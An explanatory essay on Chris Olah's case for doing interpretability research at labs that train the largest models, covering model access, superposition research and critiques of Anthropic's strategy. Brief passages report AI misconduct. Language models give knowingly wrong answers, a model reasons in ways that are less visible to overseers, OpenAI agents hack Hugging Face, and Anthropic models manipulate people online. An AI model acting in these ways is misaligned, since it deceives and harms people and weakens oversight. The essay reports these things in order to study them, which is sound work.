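# Chris Olah's case for doing interpretability research where the largest models are

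## What interpretability research needs from a model, and where Olah has worked

Chris Olah is a Canadian machine learning researcher who has studied the inner workings of neural networks at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded in 2021. His field is mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. On his website, Olah describes the job as "reverse engineering artificial neural networks into human understandable algorithms".

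In his first long interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah argued that research on making AI safe, including interpretability, has to happen at the places that train the largest models. Many interpretability researchers work elsewhere, on very small networks or on models that anyone can download. How much they lose by doing so depends on what interpretability research needs from a model.

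### Reading algorithms off the weights

A neural network is made up of units called neurons, arranged in layers. In a typical image network, each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a fixed number, called a weight, then adds up the products and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. A program sets the weights during training by showing the network huge numbers of examples and nudging every weight towards values that would have given a better answer. The numbers the neurons pass on are called activations, and they change with the input.

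Olah likens neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its code. To read the code, one has to know what the variables stand for. This is easy in the first layer of an image network, where the weights apply to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. It is harder in deeper layers, where a neuron is just a number in a list.

Researchers have two basic ways to find out what such a neuron responds to. They can run many images through the network and keep the ones that produce the highest activation. The trouble is that a neuron that fires on photographs of dogs on lawns might be responding to the lawn. The other way is feature visualization, which Olah helped develop. It starts from a noisy image and changes the pixels little by little so that the neuron's activation rises. Whatever ends up in the picture is there because it made the neuron fire, which separates cause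 from coincidence. (The pictures have lurid colours, since they show an extreme version of whatever sets the neuron off.)

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "curve" or "dog head facing left". A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olah's favourite example in the interview comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. The network has one pathway for dog heads facing left and another for those facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step, and at the end another neuron combines them and fires for a dog head facing either way.

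An example with invented numbers shows how weights can do this. If a photograph gives the early "left" neuron an activation of 3 and the early "right" neuron 0.5, and each neuron in the next layer has a weight of 2 from its own side and −1 from the other, the next "left" neuron gets 2 × 3 − 0.5 = 5.5. The next "right" neuron gets 2 × 0.5 − 3 = −2, which becomes zero, removing the weak evidence that the dog is facing right. The last neuron adds the two sides and gets 5.5, as it would for the photograph's mirror image. The negative weights act as a rule that a dog's head can't face both ways at once. Nobody programmed that rule, but a researcher who knows what each neuron detects can read it off the weights.

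According to Olah, researchers have understood some small pieces of a network well enough to write the weights for a replacement by hand and splice it into the original, which is a demanding test of their explanation. In 2021, the largest circuit he thought anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (roughly, weights), while the largest language models already had hundreds of billions.

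Besides size, another obstacle is that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. The best-known toy-model papers are about this hypothesis, but Cammarata rejects it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026. Cammarata and Olah found the original example of superposition in 2019, and Cammarata now thinks they misread it. Cammarata presents the essay's view as a working hypothesis. The question matters in practice because, if features do overlap, a researcher usually has to train a second network on the first one's activations to separate them. If they don't, studying the neurons directly may be enough.

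Olah has more and less ambitious hopes for how interpretability could improve safety. At best, people would understand a powerful AI system completely and could be confident that it was doing nothing dangerous. Failing that, they might understand one aspect of its behavior, such as whether it is being manipulative at a given moment. If even that proved impossible, they might still catch some problems some of the time and get a second chance to build the system properly.

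### What each level of access allows

Researchers differ a lot in how much of a model they can access. Those with the least access can only send prompts and read the replies, along with any written reasoning that the developer shows. This is enough to study behaviour, for instance by asking the same question in twenty different ways. Olah objects to relying on it because tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test, and because a system can do the right thing for the wrong reasons. The written reasoning also helps less than it used to. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

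Some developers also share output probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% may well return the same word. With the probabilities, a researcher can tell the two apart, notice that a small change to the prompt has moved 51% to 70%, and measure how well the model predicts a given text. The researcher still can't see the computation that produced the probabilities.

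Mechanistic interpretability in the full sense requires access to a model's weights and activations. In feature visualization, for example, a researcher who wants to know which way to change a pixel has to calculate how the change would affect the chosen neuron through every layer in between, and that calculation uses the weights. Researchers with the weights can also test whether a supposed circuit produces the model's answer by intervening on it, such as by setting one neuron to zero and checking whether the answer changes.

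A recent tool for language models has the same requirement. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, a method for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers, before they show up in any output. It uses Jacobians, which are tables of how much each number in a computation would shift if an earlier one shifted slightly. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the previous version. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code, and their public demonstration runs on Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can therefore use much of what a lab invents at this level, provided they have a model to use it on.

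Finished weights don't show how the network came to be that way. To study that, a researcher needs the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron would seem to have two unrelated functions if a researcher saw it only at the end of training, but the checkpoints show a single function that expanded. With the training data, a researcher could also look for the examples that made it expand.

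Researchers who lack a network's checkpoints can retrain it and save their own. Cammarata did this with InceptionV1 and trained improved versions of it across a 300-fold range of sizes. This works for a small image classifier, but no university group could afford to retrain one of today's largest language models.

The most demanding kind of access is to a model still in training. With it, researchers can watch for a bad tendency as it forms, change the data or the reward, and see whether the tendency goes away. They can also argue for stopping the run. Lindsey says the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team have shifted over the past year, partly because the company needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour during training and deployment, and to anticipate how training will shape later models. Only the developer can grant this access, and a job at the company doesn't guarantee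 it. Olah said in 2021 that it is very hard to get involved in a model project while other people are still working on it.

Researchers commonly refer to toy, open-weight and closed models. The first name describes a model's size and purpose, and the other two describe who has access to its weights. A toy model is a very small network built or trained to show one phenomenon clearly. Its maker has full access to it, including the training run, and can repeat the whole experiment with little compute. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its training data and code may stay private, so outsiders can often examine the inside of the finished network but not trace how it developed during training. Some open-weight models are large. Cammarata reports studies of neurons in Qwen3-32B and in Kimi K3, which belongs to a class of models with up to trillions of parameters. With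 a closed model, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, only the developer holds the weights, and outsiders send text and get text back, sometimes with a few probabilities.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. A frontier lab is a company that trains such models. The access gap is the difference between what a lab's employees and outside researchers can do with the lab's best models. It is widest for unreleased models, because outsiders can't even get text output from them.

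### Google Brain, OpenAI, Anthropic

Olah has no university degree. He described his career about a week after the technical interview, in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to pursue projects outside university. He spent about a year on 3D printers and then turned to machine learning, learning much of it from Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks. He began visiting research groups to give talks. After one at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, which then had about 30 people. The internship lasted two years and became a full-time job.

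Olah went to Google because someone senior made him an offer. He already knew what he wanted to do there. He says he was obsessed with the fact that neural networks could do things no human knew how to program, and that nobody knew how the networks did them.

Accounts differ on how long he stayed. The podcast's introduction gives four years, Olah himself says "five-ish", and *Who is Chris Olah?*, a profile in *Fortune* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), gives three years from 2015. Four years fits best. He can hardly have arrived much before 2014, given the year of 3D printing and the six months to a year with Nielsen, and Quiroz-Gutierrez dates his start at OpenAI to 2018.

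Olah moved to OpenAI because he wanted to build a group around what he called a very idiosyncratic vision of interpretability research, and to try open-notebook science. That means publishing research as it happens and letting outsiders join in. He talked it over with his manager and with Dean, who were both supportive, and they all agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. At OpenAI he founded the Clarity team, which set out to understand neural networks completely, circuit by circuit.

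That account contains no mention of a need for larger models. Olah did say in 2021 that one project from his OpenAI years would have been impossible without state-of-the-art models. His team studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found neurons that respond to an idea in several forms. One fires for the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the word "lemon". But he saw this benefit in hindsight and didn't give it to 80,000 Hours as a reason for having joined OpenAI. In the career interview, he told newcomers to compare specific research groups, whether at a company or in a PhD programme, and to ask how much they would learn from the people there. He didn't base this advice on model size either.

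He led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, then left with several colleagues to start Anthropic. His reasons for leaving are less well documented. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the founding group left over concerns about AI safety, but that is a journalist's summary of several people's motives. Olah's own account of his career to 80,000 Hours covers little after his work at OpenAI.

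Olah did explain Anthropic's purpose in 2021, and his argument about access to the largest models first appears in that explanation. Such access can't be his whole reason for leaving OpenAI, which was also training some of the largest models in the world. The difference he stressed was that at Anthropic, the people who scaled models up and the people who studied their safety would work as one team.

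He was still Anthropic's interpretability research lead in June 2026, when Quiroz-Gutierrez put his fortune at just under $8 billion. A co-founder of a frontier lab has an interest in the view that safety research belongs at frontier labs. Olah has acknowledged this in general terms, telling an audience at the Vatican in May 2026 that people at AI companies "will always be influenced by those incentives". Less was at stake when he first made the argument, because Anthropic had only 17 employees and no office. He used part of the interview to recruit engineers.

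## Olah's argument for working at a lab that trains the largest models

In the 2021 interview the host, Rob Wiblin, asked Olah whether a company that builds large models in order to make them safe might just bring dangerous models closer. Olah said he had a lot of sympathy for the worry. He then gave one main argument for doing it anyway, and two secondary ones. The main argument has five steps:

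1. Larger models are coming, whatever any one group does.
2. Large models differ in kind from small ones.
3. So the most valuable safety research has to use large models.
4. People who study models that somebody else trained are one to three years behind.
5. So safety researchers should join or found an organisation that trains the largest models, and work closely with the people doing the training.

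Step 1 rests mainly on the growth in computing power used to train the largest models. Danny Hernandez, a colleague of Olah's, had plotted that computing power and found that it doubled about every three and a half months. Olah thought only something really dramatic would stop this trend.

One of his two examples for step 2 was that some of the largest language models of 2021 gave wrong answers to questions they could demonstrably answer. Olah first called this lying, then said "bullshit" might be more accurate. Researchers could not have studied the problem in smaller models, because those struggled to say anything coherent.

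The other example is arithmetic. Researchers measure a language model's overall performance by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Loss falls so smoothly as models grow that people extrapolate it to models nobody has built yet. Specific skills are less predictable. Models below a certain size can't do arithmetic, then suddenly larger ones can. Olah suspected that the underlying circuit changes abruptly at that point, and that the smooth curve is the sum of many such jumps. If so, researchers can't predict from loss alone what the next model will be able to do.

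These examples don't fully support step 3. Once a problem has appeared at a certain size, researchers can study it in any model of that size, including one that is three years old. The examples therefore show only that safety research needs models that are large enough. To show that it needs the largest models, Olah has to assume that important new problems keep appearing in them. He did mention a common fear among safety researchers that the most important work will become possible only once extremely powerful systems exist. In that case, he said, closing a gap of a couple of years effectively gives researchers more time. If such a system arrived in 2030, a group two years behind would start studying it in 2032, which could be too late.

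### Who falls behind, and why

Olah called the range of one to three years "just my estimate" and said it depends on where a researcher works. A team inside a company that trains large models, but separate from the people scaling them up, might be a year behind, or perhaps only six months. He put academic labs at the other extreme, guessing that many had only a couple of GPUs (the chips that run neural networks) and no experience training even moderately large models. He thought these labs were quickly falling further behind.

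So the low end of the range applies to people who work at the companies. A safety researcher in a separate department of a frontier lab would be working on last year's model, or at best one from six months ago. This is why Olah stressed that Anthropic would work as a single team.

Olah didn't convert the lag into model size, but Hernandez's trend gives a rough idea. If computing power doubles every three and a half months, it grows about 11-fold in one year and about 1,250-fold in three.

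He named several causes of the delay. The first is infrastructure. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, and a top GPU in 2021 held about 80. Researchers have to split such a model across many chips, which breaks much of their usual software, so someone has to write replacements. The second is cost. Large models are expensive to run experiments on as well as to train, and Anthropic was already spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its computing cluster. The third is expertise, since the people who trained a model may be the only ones who know how to work with it. Finally, it is very hard for outsiders to join a model project in progress, even if they can pay for chips and engineers, so they wait until the model is finished to start building their tools.

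Olah's main example of what access makes possible was his team's work at OpenAI on CLIP's multimodal neurons, such as the one for yellow. He said the project needed both a state-of-the-art model and close work with the people developing it. It is a good example of why researchers need new models but a weaker one of why they need the largest, since CLIP was far smaller than the biggest language models of its day. CLIP differed from InceptionV1 partly because it was trained on captions, which led it to connect the colour yellow with the word. OpenAI also later published weights for CLIP, which let outsiders look for such neurons themselves.

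### Twenty to one, or two to one

Wiblin had expected Olah to defend Anthropic by saying it was a tiny part of AI research. Olah thought the comparison was more complicated and proposed multiplying three factors. The first is the share of an organisation's effort that goes into safety, which he suggested was 5% at a typical lab and 50% or 70% at Anthropic. The second is the "effectiveness multiplier", or how much more a given amount of safety work achieves with large models than without them, which he suggested was 20 to 1 "or something like this". The third is how carefully the organisation behaves towards its competitors. Olah considered the effectiveness multiplier the largest of the three.

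The table applies his figures to three invented organisations of 100 people each. One unit is the work a safety researcher without large models does in a year.

| Organisation | Safety researchers | Units at 20 to 1 | Units at 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute without large models | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lab with half its staff on safety | 50 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Lab with 5% of its staff on safety | 5 | 100 | 10 |

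At 20 to 1, the lab with half its staff on safety gets ten times as much safety work done as the institute. At 2 to 1 they tie, but the lab's other 50 people have also spent the year making models more capable. Suppose each of those 50 speeds up the race enough to cancel five units of safety work. The lab's net result is then 750 units at 20 to 1 and minus 150 at 2 to 1. Whether founding such a lab does more good than harm can therefore depend on a ratio that Olah offered as a guess.

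The calculation is different for one person choosing a job. Even at 2 to 1, someone who would do safety research full time in either place gets twice as much done at the lab, as long as their presence doesn't help the lab to race. Olah's argument therefore supports joining an existing lab more easily than starting one.

One multiplier also probably doesn't fit all safety research. For the work on CLIP neurons, it was effectively infinite if Olah is right that the project was impossible elsewhere. For a question that a researcher can settle on a small public network, it is close to 1. The average depends on how many important questions are of each kind. Olah also doubted the first factor, because he thought safety work and capabilities work on large models were too intertwined to separate cleanly.

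That first factor can also shrink. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. In the table, cutting the safety staff from 50 to 5 has the same effect as cutting the multiplier from 20 to 2.

### Evidence for a slowdown, and the cost of delay

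The first of Olah's secondary arguments was for people more pessimistic than he was. If very large models are bound to be dangerous, however careful their makers are, then the world needs something drastic, such as a moratorium on models above a certain size. Olah didn't expect that to happen without compelling evidence of the danger, and he didn't see how anyone could get such evidence without working on large models. So even a pessimist should want critical research on them.

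Elsewhere in the interview, Olah said that compelling examples of unsafe behaviour would help persuade people even if they came from much weaker systems. If so, outsiders with older models could also supply some of the evidence.

By 2026 Anthropic was arguing for slower progress. According to a company report quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, slowing development, if it were possible, would "likely be a good thing". Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that risk prevention can keep up. This fits Olah's prediction in part, since people with access to the strongest models are asking for a slowdown. But some of the most striking evidence came from incidents outside the labs.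 Benton points to hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and to Anthropic models that manipulated people on the internet. The labs had to build the models for these incidents to happen, but people could see that something had gone wrong without understanding the models' inner workings.

Olah's other secondary argument was about what people would lose without AI. If AI is powerful enough to be a grave danger, then an aligned AI, one that reliably does what people want, could do a great deal about factory farming, global poverty and neglected diseases. Wiblin recast this as weighing one risk against another, since AI might lower the chance of nuclear war or a pandemic. Olah agreed but wanted present suffering to count too, and said that missing the opportunity could be as great a failure as causing a disaster. This is a reason to want somebody to build AI well, but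 it has little to do with where interpretability researchers should work, and it doesn't settle how fast to go. Amodei makes the same point in the essay that calls for slowing down, using the example of his father, who died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived.

### Does such a lab speed up the race?

Olah worried about a race in which companies cut corners on safety to keep up with each other, but he didn't regard progress in capabilities as harmful in itself. He thought any acceleration from research like Anthropic's would be "pretty marginal", because so many others were already building large models. He also thought a lab could limit the damage by how it behaved. He said it mattered whether a lab trained models slightly smaller than the largest existing ones or larger, and that a flashy demo could attract far more investment to the field than a dry technical result. He conceded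 that whenever one group is seen to use more computing power, it reinforces the trend a little.

At first Anthropic behaved much as Olah had described. In the magazine profile *Anthropic*, Singh (2026) reports that the founders kept their model Claude from the public because they feared starting a race, but that OpenAI then started one.

Anthropic is no longer "marginal". It has grown from 17 people in 2021 to more than 5,000, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, and its models are among the strongest in the world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment is hard to reconcile with Olah's suggestion that it matters whether a lab stays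 just below the largest models.

Some critics think the founders' contribution to the race began before Anthropic existed. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows eight people who worked together at OpenAI and later founded, led or advised Anthropic. Most of them had worked directly on scaling or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3, though the essay notes that Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling. If the essay is right, some of the people who treated larger models as inevitable had helped make them inevitable. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the industry as a whole. He said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

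Amodei answered Calvin in October 2026, in a reply that Mowshowitz prints. He says Anthropic's strategy has always been a "race to the top", raising standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He adds that this works far better from the frontier. Among the sacrifices he lists is Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. Constantin (2026) reports two more in *I take responsibility*: the company held its Mythos model back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese government control.

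Amodei wants to be at the front for the influence it brings, whereas Olah wanted large models so that safety researchers could study them, and a lab slightly behind the leader would have given him most of that. A company with enough influence to raise its rivals' safety standards probably has enough to make them hurry too, so anyone who accepts Amodei's defence can't also call Anthropic's effect on the race marginal. The influence may well be real. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an otherwise critical essay, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects the company to have a lead of less than a month if it ever wants to pause and work on alignment.

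On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The signatories disagree about how fast AI should go. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that they include both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI as soon as possible. They share the complaint that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its reputation.

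Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety also criticised Anthropic for its February 2026 decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. This criticism bears directly on Olah's argument, because interpretability research inside a lab can prevent a disaster only if the lab is willing to stop when the research turns up something bad. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

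Anthropic came closest to answering in a spokesperson's comment to Nolan, which addressed safety critics in general. The spokesperson repeated the phrase "race to the top" and said the company remained true to its vision. Amodei (2026) gave a fuller defence the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that when many groups can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. He writes that whether people keep control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it and on whether its developers will hold it back.

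That is close to Olah's position in 2021, and it shares the assumption that somebody will build these systems regardless. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, objects to how AI companies use that assumption. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Anthropic can cite SB 53 and Amodei's call for a slower pace in its defense, though critics can cite the pledge it dropped.

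### Shared instruments and small experiments

Wiblin also asked what researchers with small budgets could contribute. Olah replied that not everyone doing interpretability needs to train models, because a few organisations could train them once and many people could then study them. He admitted to a somewhat selfish interest in promoting this answer, and said that how to share the models safely was an open question. Anthropic was trying to hire a security specialist at the time, partly to stop hackers from stealing its models.

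He also compared machine learning to sciences that need expensive equipment. Nobody expects a research group to build its own airliner, space telescope or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Those fields have found ways to organise large experiments together. He said machine learning was going through a painful change from a subject like mathematics, where a PhD student had all the resources they could use, to one more like particle physics.

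In his main argument, Olah offered two choices, studying other people's models late or training your own. The CERN comparison suggests a third. University physicists run experiments on a machine their universities don't own, while it is still the best in the world. An equivalent for AI would give outside researchers early access to a lab's largest models, with the lab's engineers maintaining the tools. The difficulty is that CERN belongs to governments that want physicists to use it, whereas frontier labs are competing companies with secrets to protect.

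Olah also thought that people could learn useful things about large models from careful, rigorous small-scale work. His example was research on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its performance, some of which researchers had found using fairly small models. He hoped that safety might have scaling laws too, which would let people predict whether a model too big to build yet would be aligned. If such laws exist, step 3 of his argument is weaker, because researchers could learn some of what they need to know about the largest models without having one.

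## The case for toy models and small models

Besides scaling laws, Olah had another reason to value small-scale work. He told 80,000 Hours that neural networks are very easy to misunderstand and that researchers disagree a lot about them, so it helps to study pieces small enough that people can "really objectively understand what's going on". He called this an "epistemic foundation" for the field. The drawback is the gap in size between a circuit of 50,000 parameters and a model with hundreds of billions.

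Olah was optimistic about scaling interpretability up to large models, partly because of what he calls universality. Networks with different designs, trained on different data, tend to form the same features and even the same circuits. If so, a researcher who works out a circuit in a small network has learned something about larger ones too. Patterns also repeat within a network, so one explanation can cover many circuits.

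His own work on CLIP suggests where universality stops holding. CLIP's early layers resembled those of other vision models, but the abstract neurons near the end, such as the one for yellow, were unlike anything his team had seen. If they had studied only a smaller or older model, they would have learned about the early layers but not the abstract neurons.

### Five features in two dimensions

Researchers studying superposition can't check whether a real network stores more features than it has neurons, because nobody has a list of the features it uses. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features. Olah co-wrote the paper, and most of his co-authors worked at Anthropic.

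The input to their toy model is a list of *n* numbers called *x*, and each number stands for one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model has to squeeze the list into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers, then reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

*W* is a table of weights in which each column gives the direction for one feature. The model stores a feature by moving *h* in that direction. Multiplying by *Wᵀ*, the same table with rows and columns swapped, measures how far *h* points along each feature's direction. The biases *b* are learned constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the squared difference between *x* and *x′* small, giving more weight to features that the researchers marked as important.

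The paper's opening example has five features and only two dimensions. When the features are nearly always present, the model uses one dimension for each of the two most important features and does not represent the other three. When the features are sparse, it represents all five, in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

Some arithmetic shows why sparsity matters. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart as seen from the centre, and the others are 144 degrees apart. Suppose every direction has length 1, there is no bias, and only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. Before ReLU, the model computes 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving two false readings of 0.31, which a negative bias can shrink or remove.

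If features 1 and 3 are both present, the result is much worse. The model's readings are 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which isn't there. The pentagon is therefore a good arrangement only if features rarely occur together. In one experiment that produced a regular pentagon, each feature was present 5% of the time, so two or more occurred together in about 2% of inputs. If each had been present half the time, two or more would have occurred together in 81% of inputs.

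A version of the model without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, because it can't discard the interference. With the ReLU, the switch to superposition is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues studied this switch in an even smaller model, with two features and one dimension. It can store either feature alone or both in opposite directions. They calculated which option should work best for each combination of sparsity and importance, then trained ten models at each setting. The calculation and the experiment both showed a sharp boundary between the options, and nobody could map a large language model's behaviour this thoroughly.

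"Toy Models of Superposition" proves that neural networks can use superposition, but not that language models do. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspect that some of the neat geometry is specific to their toy model.

### From the toy to Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers usually separate overlapping features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list of candidate features. Like the pentagon, it depends on only a few features being active at once.

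In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic tried this on a very small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The transformer had a single layer of 512 neurons, from which the company extracted more than 4,000 features. The neurons themselves had made little sense. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and extracted up to 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and several related to deception.

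The three steps required very different resources. Anyone can rerun some of the toy experiments in a notebook that Elhage and colleagues published. A well-equipped university group could have trained the one-layer transformer. Only Anthropic could do the third step, testing whether the tool worked on a frontier model, because only Anthropic had Claude's weights. So the idea and the first test of the tool didn't require a frontier model, but the third step did.

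Researchers also applied sparse autoencoders to older networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that the autoencoders found curve detectors in InceptionV1 that nobody had spotted by examining single neurons. The autoencoders also split some neurons that seemed to have several functions into features with clearer functions.

### Cammarata's challenge

Cammarata co-wrote the early circuits papers with Olah and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. The October 2026 essay argues that the field adopted superposition based on misread evidence from InceptionV1. One example was the neuron that responds to cats and cars, which Cammarata now thinks detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Another was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons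 and be stored there for later use. Cammarata has since found that nothing later in the network retrieves it, and knows of no other published example.

The other evidence came from the network's last layer, where almost no neuron seemed to have a clear meaning. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with existing design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

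The retrained versions cover a 300-fold range of sizes, so they are also a good test of superposition. If networks overlap features when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have the most neurons that respond to unrelated things. Instead, they had neurons for broader categories. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

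Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (These neurons can have positive or negative activations, and each sign is a pole.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in much larger models, such as Kimi K3.

These figures are preliminary, and they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023. Both the tools and the models have changed since then, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from each.

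In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. But the paper also reports that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

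Other researchers were less impressed by the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a major change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a researcher can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

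The 2024 work on curve detectors also fits poorly with Cammarata's argument. It concerns the early layers of InceptionV1, but the design faults the essay describes mainly explain the confusion in the later layers.

Some of the best support comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

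The toy-model result may still hold in a narrower form. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects overlapping features in a transformer's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, where there is more need to save space. Linsefors argues, based partly on work with toy models of computation, that overlapping features in the neurons would create too much interference. If that is correct, Elhage and colleagues found a real mechanism, but the field looked for it in the wrong part of the network.

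This history is mixed evidence for studying small models. InceptionV1 is a small network by modern standards, yet people who had examined it more closely than anyone has examined a language model were wrong about it for years. They relied on a single circuit for their main example. But Cammarata could find the mistake only because the network took little enough compute to retrain many times with one thing changed.

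### Do stronger models get easier to interpret?

Olah once suspected that small models might be the wrong place to look because they can be harder to understand than large ones. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2019) includes a diagram of this idea. In the diagram, very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones fall into a "valley of confused abstractions", because they are too weak to represent the right concepts and use a messy mixture of shortcuts instead. The concepts become crisp near human ability and increasingly alien beyond it. Olah commented that the post described his views pretty accurately. He expected the alien concepts to take more and more effort to grasp, but to be extremely useful to people who could grasp them.

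On this view, researchers would be better off with a fairly strong model than a weak one, and small models alone couldn't prepare them for the alien stage. But the evidence for the diagram was thin. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post, objected that image classifiers might only appear to use human-like concepts, since nobody knew how the networks built them. He added that even simple concepts can be hard to recover, just as neuroscientists can't read a person's ideas from their neurons.

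Language models also don't seem to follow the curve. In the forum discussion *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Nanda says that tiny image models turned out to be very hard to interpret but tiny transformers fairly easy. Olah replied that he had drawn the diagram for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He still thought image models had become clearer from AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, to InceptionV1, but he listed several other possible reasons for this, including less overfitting (memorising the training examples) and less superposition.

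Cammarata's retrained networks suggest another explanation. AlexNet and InceptionV1 differ in design as well as strength, and Cammarata made InceptionV1 much clearer by changing only its design. The improved version was also broadly legible at every size in the 300-fold range, with no valley.

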